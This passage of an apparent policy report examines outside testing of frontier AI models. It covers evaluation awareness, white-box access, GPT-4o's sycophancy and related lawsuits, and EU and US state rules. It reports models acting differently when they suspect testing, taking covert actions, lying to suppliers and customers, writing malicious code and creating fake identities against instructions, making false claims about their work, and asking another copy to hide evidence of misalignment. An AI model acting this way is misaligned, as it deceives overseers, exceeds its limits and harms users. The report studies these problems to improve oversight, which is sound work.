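The Opus 4.6 system card confirms that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because of the model's evaluation awareness, although time was also a factor. Apollo received two early versions of the model, on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February. In a summary written with Anthropic, Apollo explained that developing suitable experiments would have taken significant time. It asked readers not to treat its preliminary work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

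That request makes sense because good behaviour in a test is evidence of alignment only if a misaligned model would probably have behaved worse. If a misaligned model would recognise the test and behave just as well, the result cannot distinguish it from an aligned one.

Apollo found that Opus 4.6 often mentioned being tested, while UK AISI saw this in only 2.3% of interactions. They used different tests and may have had different snapshots of the model, so the rate seems to depend on the test as well as the model. Even figures from the same evaluator can be hard to compare. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports a rate of 22.1% from Apollo's tests, but its card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, probably because Apollo used different tasks or counted differently.

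Apollo's rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was only 16%. Apollo cautioned that the model might be less aware of tests, or that its awareness might be less visible. In one sandbagging test, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of cases. A wrong guess can still distort a result, because the model may adjust its behaviour to suit the purpose it guessed.

In May 2026, Apollo Research proposed deeper white-box access as a remedy in a paper written with the auditing institute AVERI. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* argues that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box test. Its most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another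 comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

The experiment supports Apollo's argument that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. But the effect is limited, since o3 still took covert action in more than one in eight cases that included reasoning about a test.

Reading a model's reasoning reveals evaluation awareness only when the model puts it into words. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while producing an answer. These indicated evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. Outsiders with black-box access could not have made this comparison.

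Apollo recommends that evaluators get at least the model's raw reasoning, its activations and relevant tools, a version with reduced safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. It also asks for access to steering, a technique that changes a model's internal signals. Anthropic used steering on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to suppress signals linked to evaluation awareness, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Apollo's proposal would require companies to offer outside evaluators an equivalent of any access they use in their own tests, unless they could show that the evaluators did not need it.

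This equal-access rule seems reasonable, because otherwise an outsider has to check the company's conclusion with weaker tools than the company used. Apollo would benefit commercially from the rule, but the experiments by OpenAI and Anthropic support its technical argument. Apollo suggests using isolated testing environments to protect companies' secrets, though it acknowledges that researchers still have to work out the technical details.

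Steering also alters the model's internal signals, so the tested model differs from the one people will use, and the alteration itself may cause some of the bad behaviour. Evaluators cannot be sure, either, that they have suppressed every sign that the model recognises a test. Deeper access would therefore make good results more informative but not conclusive.

### What these tests can still find

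Evaluation awareness undermines good results much more than bad ones. A model that lies in a test has shown that it will lie in at least some circumstances, and it lied despite conditions that may have encouraged good behaviour. GPT-5.5's false claims about its programming work are therefore useful evidence, even though the model often recognised tests.

Outsiders sometimes find bad behaviour in tests designed for another purpose. Andon Labs wanted to measure how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending-machine business. The model tried to fix prices with competitors and lied to suppliers about exclusive deals and to customers about refunds. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise profit, which Anthropic noted was unusually direct. But real businesses could write similar instructions, and Anthropic used the finding to warn its customers about such instructions.

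In a more serious example, described by Transformer, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in an imitation of the cybersecurity incidents of summer 2026. Astra wrote malicious code for an outside software project and created fake identities to deceive its developers, in some cases after explicit instructions not to use the internet. UK AISI noted that the model often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have acted differently in reality. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before they acted out of scope, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated doesn't guarantee that its actions are safe.

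Apollo's results for Astra were less useful because the model rarely misbehaved and often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo wrote that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment. UK AISI, by contrast, found a problem that OpenAI needed to know about, which illustrates how outside tests can be better at revealing problems than at ruling them out.

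A clean test record would offer limited reassurance even if models never recognised tests. When a tester sees no sabotage in *n* independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean record over 1,000 attempts is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million uses. This limit applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in tests. UK AISI warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

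Better scores can be a cause for concern. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of a model to conceal evidence of misalignment. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face incident, thought that a sudden fall to almost zero in specific misbehaviours by Astra suggested that OpenAI had suppressed particular symptoms without removing the underlying tendencies.

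This argument could make misalignment impossible to disprove, because even good results would count as evidence that the model is concealing it. METR answers that deep access to a company's internal systems could help evaluators tell real improvement from better evasion. They could, for instance, check whether a behaviour had also become rarer in ordinary work, and whether the company had trained the model on situations resembling the test.

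OpenAI has published results from a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks represent normal use better than invented dilemmas do, but outsiders cannot repeat the simulation without OpenAI's private data. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to identify which alignment tests it had built after training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

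### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 studied four AI companies and the AI agents working inside them, whereas a system card normally covers one model, or a few related ones, at release. Part of the project examined what these agents were able to do, and METR found that they were already doing significant engineering work.

METR (2026) considers such assessments much more promising for misalignment than the current focus on one model when it is publicly released, partly because evaluators can repeat them periodically. A misaligned model could do damage even in a company that never released it. The risk also depends on things a test of the model alone cannot measure, such as how much access agents have, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts and how quickly staff respond.

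Evaluators who study a whole company have less time for each model, and their conclusions can quickly become outdated. The report covered February and March 2026, and by the time METR published it in May, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Evaluators also need material that only the companies can provide, including records of misbehaviour by their own agents. Companies cannot share incidents they failed to notice, so a small number of reported incidents might reflect good behaviour or poor monitoring.

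### Who should do this work

Developers are best placed to run most of these tests. They know what went into a model's training, can read and alter its internal signals, and see how it behaves in months of real work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran about 2,400 automated investigations, reviewed training data and studied internal use. No outsider could have matched that in three days. But the company wanted to release the model, and its own staff decided which findings were serious. When developers train a model against their own alignment tests, they can also become unable to tell whether it has improved outside those tests.

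Specialist non-profits can apply the same methods to several companies' models. Apollo has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it could report in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. Apollo showed some independence by declining to assess Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But Anthropic still released the model, and Apollo needs each company's permission to test its next one.

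The case for involving governments is that they are independent of the industry and could have the power to demand access. UK AISI is independent but cannot demand access. Apollo wants governments to define what access an adequate test requires, while leaving room for outside specialists to do the testing. This division of labour makes sense, because governments are better able to set terms that a company cannot negotiate away, and the specialists have more experience with the methods. Governments would still need enough expertise to recognise when a test meets the access standard but leaves the question unanswered.

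## Harm to users and society: chatbots, mental health and discrimination

A chatbot can harm its users by flattering someone who needs to hear disagreement, encouraging emotional dependence, or working less well for people with some accents. These harms don't require the model to scheme, hack or help anyone build a weapon, and outside evaluators seldom test for them before release. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model from May 2024 until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. OpenAI withdrew one update to the model because it was too flattering, and families have sued the company over deaths in which they say ChatGPT played a part.

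### What outsiders tested before GPT-4o's release

The individual testers OpenAI recruited for GPT-4o worked from early March to late June 2024. They spoke 45 languages between them, and some had expertise in psychology, healthcare or child safety. OpenAI says they looked for forbidden content, including self-harm, as well as bias, private information and "anthropomorphism risks", which arise when people treat a model as if it were human.

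Outsiders tested GPT-4o for self-harm as a type of content the model must not produce. Such a test does not measure whether the model responds well to someone who grows more distressed over weeks of conversation. The first group of testers had only single exchanges with the model. Later groups had longer conversations, and the last group, of 65 people, used the voice feature in the iPhone app much as a customer would. OpenAI does not describe any of this testing as a study of long-term use.

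In August 2024, more than eight months before the flattering update, OpenAI reported that some users in early testing had spoken to the model as if they had a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together." The company said these cases seemed harmless but wanted to know how such effects might develop over longer periods. It called for independent academic studies as well as its own, and said it intended to study emotional reliance further.

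METR and Apollo Research began testing GPT-4o for autonomy and scheming only after its text version was public, and those tests would have revealed little about users' wellbeing anyway.

### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

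The problem came from how OpenAI trains its models. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, and reward signals score them for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The model learns to produce answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

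Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of its own expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It decided to go ahead because users had reacted well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

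On Sunday 27 April OpenAI responded to the model's sycophancy by changing its standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

No outside test of the update is reported. OpenAI said it used external red-teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and a personality change in an existing model would not normally count as either. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The outside tests of 2024 are therefore weak evidence about the model people were using in April 2025, although it had the same name.

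An outside psychologist might well have noticed the flattery, since some of OpenAI's own testers sensed a problem. But OpenAI overruled those testers and could have overruled an outsider too. It had no rule that a bad result of this kind would stop a release. After the rollback, it promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also said it might let volunteers try some models early, but it did not announce a role for outside evaluators.

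### The lawsuits over self-harm

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He died two weeks before the flattering update, so the case is about the earlier version of GPT-4o.

His parents sued in August 2025. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. They also allege that the company removed safeguards over time.

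OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in its formal answer that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Metz reports for Bloomberg that the family's lawyer called this answer "disturbing", partly because OpenAI argued that Raine had broken its terms of use.

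OpenAI's figure does not settle the dispute, because a chatbot could recommend professional help many times and still respond harmfully in other messages. Similarly, a test that checks whether single answers mention a crisis line could give a model a high score but miss harmful responses over a long conversation.

Other families have brought similar cases, and a California court has coordinated many of them in one proceeding. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, draws on the plaintiffs' motion, which covered eight of the cases. Five were wrongful death claims, about people aged 16 to 48. Only two of the eight cases involved minors, so child safety tests alone would miss much of the alleged harm.

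In a separate federal case, about a man who killed his mother and then himself, a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). These procedural decisions allow the cases to proceed without deciding whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

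### What OpenAI added, and who checked it

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it hoped to improve them. It later added parental controls, which can alert parents if the company determines that a teenager may be in distress.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The company also created two tests, one covering signs of delusions, psychosis or mania and the other covering unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI added both to its standard safety review before release.

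The experts mostly acted as advisers. OpenAI says it defines the possible harms, begins to measure them, and then has outside mental health and safety experts review its definitions and policies. Their review is valuable because a software company might otherwise define a healthy answer badly. But an adviser helps the company decide what good behaviour is, while an external evaluator tests whether the model behaves that way and can reach a conclusion the company dislikes.

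Some of the work was closer to evaluation. The experts reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' answers, and The Decoder reported that GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer problematic ones than GPT-4o. Clinicians' judgements are better evidence than an automated score, but OpenAI recruited the clinicians and reported the combined result, and no separate organisation issued a conclusion under its own name. The physicians and psychologists advising OpenAI had much the same role as the biology experts it invited to test GPT-5.

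OpenAI runs the two new tests itself and uses AI models to grade the answers. The table shows the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies, as reported in the company's cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% |
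| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 91.5% | 95.5% |

OpenAI deliberately built the tests from cases its models handled badly, so the low early scores do not mean that ChatGPT failed most distressed users. That choice also makes a large improvement easier to achieve. Still, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on both tests than the model before it. The tests also seem to have changed, as OpenAI had warned they might. In October 2025, OpenAI gave the August model 50.7% for emotional reliance, but the figure for the same model in its next system card was 68.8%. Outsiders who can't see the questions can't tell how much of a change in score comes from the model and how much from the test.

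GPT-5 is also the main example of a model that outsiders tested for psychological harm. The Future of Life Institute records that Microsoft's AI Red Team examined psychosocial harms before the release. But the version OpenAI initially released did poorly on the two tests that OpenAI built afterwards. Microsoft's testers may have used easier cases, or they may have found problems that OpenAI had not yet fixed. They may also have tested only GPT-5 Thinking, the version that outside assessors received, not the faster model that OpenAI lists as GPT-4o's direct successor.

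### Bias, privacy, child safety and political influence

Outside testing of other everyday harms is also patchy, and public accounts of it are often brief. The table gives examples of outside tests done before release.

| Subject | Examples of outside work |
|---|---|
| Bias | GPT-4o: individual testers |
| Privacy | GPT-4o: individual testers; OpenAI's deep research: outside testers |
| Child safety | GPT-4o: individual testers, some with expertise in the subject |
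| Political influence | Gemini 3 Pro: unnamed testers, on extremism and harms to democracy; Gemini 4 Argon: tests of harmful manipulation |
| "Societal risk" | Gemini 2.5 Pro: unnamed testers |

Google's tests are the second main counterexample, because they show that a large developer can commission outside work on harm to society before release. But their value is hard to judge because the Future of Life Institute's entry does not define "societal risk", which could mean discrimination, election interference or several other things.

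For the GPT-4o card, outside testers helped to identify what to measure, but OpenAI decided how to measure it and what score was good enough. OpenAI turned some of the testers' material into tests, then ran and scored them itself. One test checked whether the model would refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence or religion from their voice, and would answer cautiously when asked about their accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84% during development. OpenAI also tested the model on a range of human voices and found that it did slightly, but not significantly, worse than on the company's own synthetic voices.

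The known outside tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 cover other subjects. Among tests of the newest models, those of Gemini 4 Argon for harmful manipulation come closest to covering political influence. OpenAI mentions external testers of GPT-5.6's safeguards in a passage mainly about cyber and biological risks. Companies may still have had individuals examine bias, privacy or child safety as part of general red-teaming, as OpenAI did in 2024.

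Bias and privacy are hard to test partly because they lack agreed measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers report results on standard capability benchmarks, but few report results on fairness, privacy and similar qualities. It also found that the standardised data needed to track fairness and privacy over time does not exist, and that improving one quality can worsen another. Stronger privacy, for example, can reduce fairness. A company that wanted an outside test of bias would first have to agree with the evaluator on which kinds of unequal treatment matter most.

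### The criticism that catastrophe crowds out other harms

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 Safety Index reports that one member of its expert panel found an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" among even the leading companies, with "no discussion of how risks are chosen". The panellist considered the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The Institute adds that such a narrow definition invites accusations of "safety-washing", in which a company presents its product as safer than its rivals' when they differ little in the areas that matter most.

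The panellist's remark about how companies choose risks is too sweeping, since OpenAI published its criteria for tracked risks in 2025. Applying those criteria to GPT-4o still shows what the panellist may have meant. Harm from emotional dependence meets the criteria of being plausible and, if someone dies, irremediable. But OpenAI measures severity by mass casualties or huge economic losses. Harms that affect people one at a time, with a disputed cause in each case, are unlikely to be counted towards such a total, however many people use the product.

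Academic work supports the criticism in part. Brundage and colleagues found that company policies do not fully cover emotional dependence or the encouragement of self-harm. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because more people are using AI and human editors choose the entries, mainly from English-language media and prominent cases. It still suggests that harm from released products is common enough to study systematically.

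Another Safety Index reviewer pointed out that sycophancy can be a case of alignment "working 'too well'". The flattering version of GPT-4o pleased users because its training rewarded that, and it had no hidden aim. Outside tests for scheming are designed to detect models that work against people's wishes, so they are poorly suited to detecting one that follows those wishes too closely.

The critics also struggle to measure these harms. The Safety Index bases its "current harms" grades largely on standard safety benchmarks, which the Institute admits probably understate the harm. The Institute lists psychosis, self-harm and the loss of independent thinking among the effects that are hard to measure or to attribute to a company. Blaming developers alone for not commissioning such tests would be unfair, because few people know how to design them.

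### Whether markets and existing law are enough

One reply is that companies already have strong reasons to prevent routine harms. Customers leave companies that treat them badly, and injured people can sue. On this view, outside evaluators should focus on dangers that those pressures are too weak to prevent.

Users' ratings helped to make an update to GPT-4o too flattering, and a successful trial with users persuaded OpenAI to release it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after monitoring that included users' reactions. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, the company concluded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People often enjoy flattery, at least at first, so markets are a poor safeguard against this kind of harm.

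*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told people, particularly parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that the company released models without enough safety testing and used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent. If the states win, developers will have a stronger reason to obtain independent evidence before making safety claims, though a cautious company could instead make fewer claims.

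It is harder to tell whether lawsuits have improved testing so far. OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raine suit, and its two mental health tests followed within about two months. But when it launched GPT-5 earlier in August, it had already said it was working on better tests for emotional distress. Courts also act slowly: more than 15 months after the Raines sued, their case was still open, and OpenAI had replaced the model involved several times. A court can award a family compensation or order a company to change its conduct, but it cannot check each new model before release.

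### Whether researchers can wait for the release

Another reply is that academics can study chatbots once they are public, which is true for many harms. For example, a researcher can send a released model thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers. Discrimination also often depends on how an employer or bank uses a model, which nobody can fully test before release.

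The flattering update was available for only about four days, so an academic study of it would have been almost impossible. But longer studies of chatbots were possible, since OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had carried out a randomised study of their psychosocial effects before the update. The missing step was to connect such research to release decisions.

Research after release is better suited to studying harms that develop over months. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 was under three weeks, which is too short to observe a person gradually withdrawing from friends. OpenAI typically tests for emotional reliance with very long conversations, and has added measurements from live use. A long simulated conversation can show whether a model's safeguards weaken as it goes on, but not how a real person changes between conversations or what happens when the model remembers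 that person.

Short tests can also miss rare harms, just as they can miss rare sabotage. In a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, a serious failure that affected one user in a million would affect 500 people a week.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting, a system for collecting reports of harm after release, because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious outcome. It also supports third-party evaluation and legal protection for the evaluators. Evaluators could use reports of harm to choose which situations to include in the next pre-release test. The reports would be more useful if outsiders could also examine a sample of actual conversations, which are mostly visible only to the company and the user. Users' privacy is a good reason to limit such access, but the limits leave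 researchers to work from lawsuits, news stories and whatever the company publishes.

### Whether severe misuse has to come first

The most persuasive argument for the present priorities is that some harms leave no time to learn from experience. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o in a day, but it could not recall a pathogen that someone had made with a model's help. If an evaluator has time for only one test before a launch, the possibility of mass casualties is a good reason to test for biological risks.

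A rollback does not undo every effect of a chatbot, because it cannot reverse a death. The argument for weapons tests justifies doing them first, but not making them the only outside tests. The people who could test for emotional dependence are mostly psychiatrists, psychologists and social scientists, who would not otherwise be testing whether models help with nerve agents. The two kinds of work do compete for some resources, such as the developer's staff time and access to the unreleased model. But OpenAI involved more than 170 mental health experts in 2025, so a shortage of qualified people is a weak explanation for the lack of independent tests.

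An outside test that addressed the GPT-4o case would need clinicians to choose the situations, run long conversations with the version the public will get, and publish their own findings. It would also have to be repeated for major updates. Three weeks would be enough to detect excessive flattery or safeguards that fail late in a conversation. Detecting slower effects on users would still require studies that continue after the release.

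## Laws and codes that name the risks to be tested

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that limit how freely AI developers can choose which risks to assess. The rules name risks that every developer must assess, require developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessments, or require an auditor to check that a developer follows its own framework. Only the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines a list of risks with a commitment to have outsiders test for each one. US federal policy adds little, because Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and covers only cyber risks.

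### The four risks in the EU code

The code offers companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its safety chapter concerns models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In the chapter, the European Commission (2025) names four risks that signatories must assess for every such model:

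- **CBRN:** the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

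The code treats AI research automation as one possible source of loss of control, alongside deception, self-replication and resistance to correction, and doesn't give it a separate heading. A developer could therefore commission an outside test only for deception and argue that it had covered loss of control. The public record for GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern, since outsiders tested its alignment but none is reported to have tested its ability to automate research.

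Developers must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. They have to consider examples such as risks to public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination and democratic processes. But the developer decides whether any of these is a systemic risk of its model, and to qualify, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Flattery like GPT-4o's in April 2025 might not qualify, because much weaker models can flatter people too. Developers also have an incentive to keep the list short, because each risk they add brings its own duty of outside evaluation.

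Companies have less discretion over the four named risks. The chapter's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to define measurable tiers for each named risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Companies may use other criteria only for risks outside the list. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework, written partly to comply with the code, has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

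### When a developer must use outsiders

With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 of the code requires a company to have qualified independent external evaluators test its model "with regards to the systemic risk", in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in that risk, and the company must give them adequate access, information and time.

A company does not need an outside test if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company judges this separately for each risk. It must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur, and the new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must also not know of any other difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

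The reference model itself may never have had an outside test. Any model released before the code was published in July 2025 can qualify if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI could therefore justify skipping an outside test of a new model for manipulation by comparing it with an older model that had no reported outside test of persuasion.

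The other exception applies when a company searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days is the code's example of an adequate search. The company may then release the model without the outside test, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The code also defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and that reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. An ordinary fee would not necessarily make an evaluator dependent, but a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer might not qualify. The definition is less clear about investors such as Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI but does not obviously depend on it.

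### One biology test under the code

Suppose a company that has signed the code develops a flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessor in biology, hacking and long autonomous tasks. An independent firm spends 20 business days testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and no outsider tests anything else.

| Named risk | Has the company met the duty? |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Yes for biology; doubtful for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
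| Cyber offence | No, unless it searched properly and found no evaluator |
| Loss of control | No, unless it searched properly and found no evaluator |
| Harmful manipulation | No, unless it found no evaluator or the model is no riskier than a reference model |

Whether a biology test is enough for CBRN depends on how strictly one reads the text. It is an evaluation of CBRN risk, so it may be enough on a literal reading. But under the code, readers should also interpret the text in light of its purpose, and a virologist's test reveals little about whether a model could help with a nuclear device. For cyber and loss of control, the company cannot easily use the exception based on comparison with an older model, because the new one is substantially more capable in ways that matter to both. That exception is most likely to apply to manipulation, if persuasion scores have not risen.

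One biology test therefore does not satisfy the code for the whole model. The reporting rules are looser. A company must explain why it used no outside evaluators to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "if no independent external evaluator was involved". The company in this example had one, so it might argue that it need not explain why no outside evaluator tested cyber risks. It would still have to justify any claim that the model was similarly safe.

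These explanations go into a report for the AI Office. The public receives at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. There is no report of outsiders testing GPT-6 Astra for manipulation, for example, and the public can't tell whether OpenAI relied on an exception or failed to meet the commitment. By contrast, the four domains listed for outside tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro match the code's four risks. The code may have influenced Google's choice, although Google had already commissioned outside work on most of these subjects.

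The code also provides for outside testing after release, which gives evaluators more freedom. Unless a model qualifies as "similarly safe", signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can apply with their own questions, but the company sets the selection criteria. The company normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, which gives it much less control than the written approval requirement in OpenAI's published contract terms.

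### Who has signed, and how enforcement stands

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that contains the duty of outside evaluation. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

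Signing the code does not guarantee a publicly reported outside test. Mistral has signed, but no outside test of Mistral Large 3 is reported. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the AI Act but can do so by other adequate means, so Meta, which has not signed, could argue that its own tests were enough. Meta nevertheless named eight outside organisations for Muse Spark. The European Commission (2025) said that for signatories it would focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the code.

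The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. No fine for a missing outside test has been reported so far.

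The AI Office's power to evaluate models could take the choice of domain away from companies more fully than the code does, because the Office could test for a risk that no company had asked anyone to examine. It would need enough skilled staff to do this, and in 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They pointed to UK AISI as evidence that a government can recruit leading specialists. The Office also has to learn of problems in time. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

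### The three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025), as published by AGORA, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

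This list is narrower than the EU's. It omits mass manipulation, and the single-incident rule excludes harms that accumulate one person at a time, such as emotional dependence. The states' cyber definition concerns attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while the EU code covers help for human hackers. Irregular's finding that GPT-5.5 significantly helped novice attackers is therefore clearly relevant to the EU's cyber risk but only indirectly relevant to the states' version.

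The main duties in all three laws apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework that includes their approach to using third parties. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". They can include this summary in a system card.

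The disclosure rule does not require outside testing, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders took part. It also does not expressly require companies to name the evaluators or say which risks each one tested, so Google's account of unnamed testers for Gemini 3 Pro might be enough. The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason not to exaggerate the outside work they describe.

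| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Four, plus others the developer identifies | Three kinds of model conduct | Same as California | Same as California |
| Outside tests | Required for each risk, with exceptions | Disclose the extent | Disclose the extent | Disclose the extent |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
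| Start | AI Act duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

California and New York both considered requiring audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have had auditors check each year whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, this requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The original RAISE Act also required outside auditors, but legislators removed that provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York's financial regulator, which administers the law, may still consider further reporting requirements, and could use that power to make companies list the outside tests for each risk.

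### What Illinois's auditor must examine

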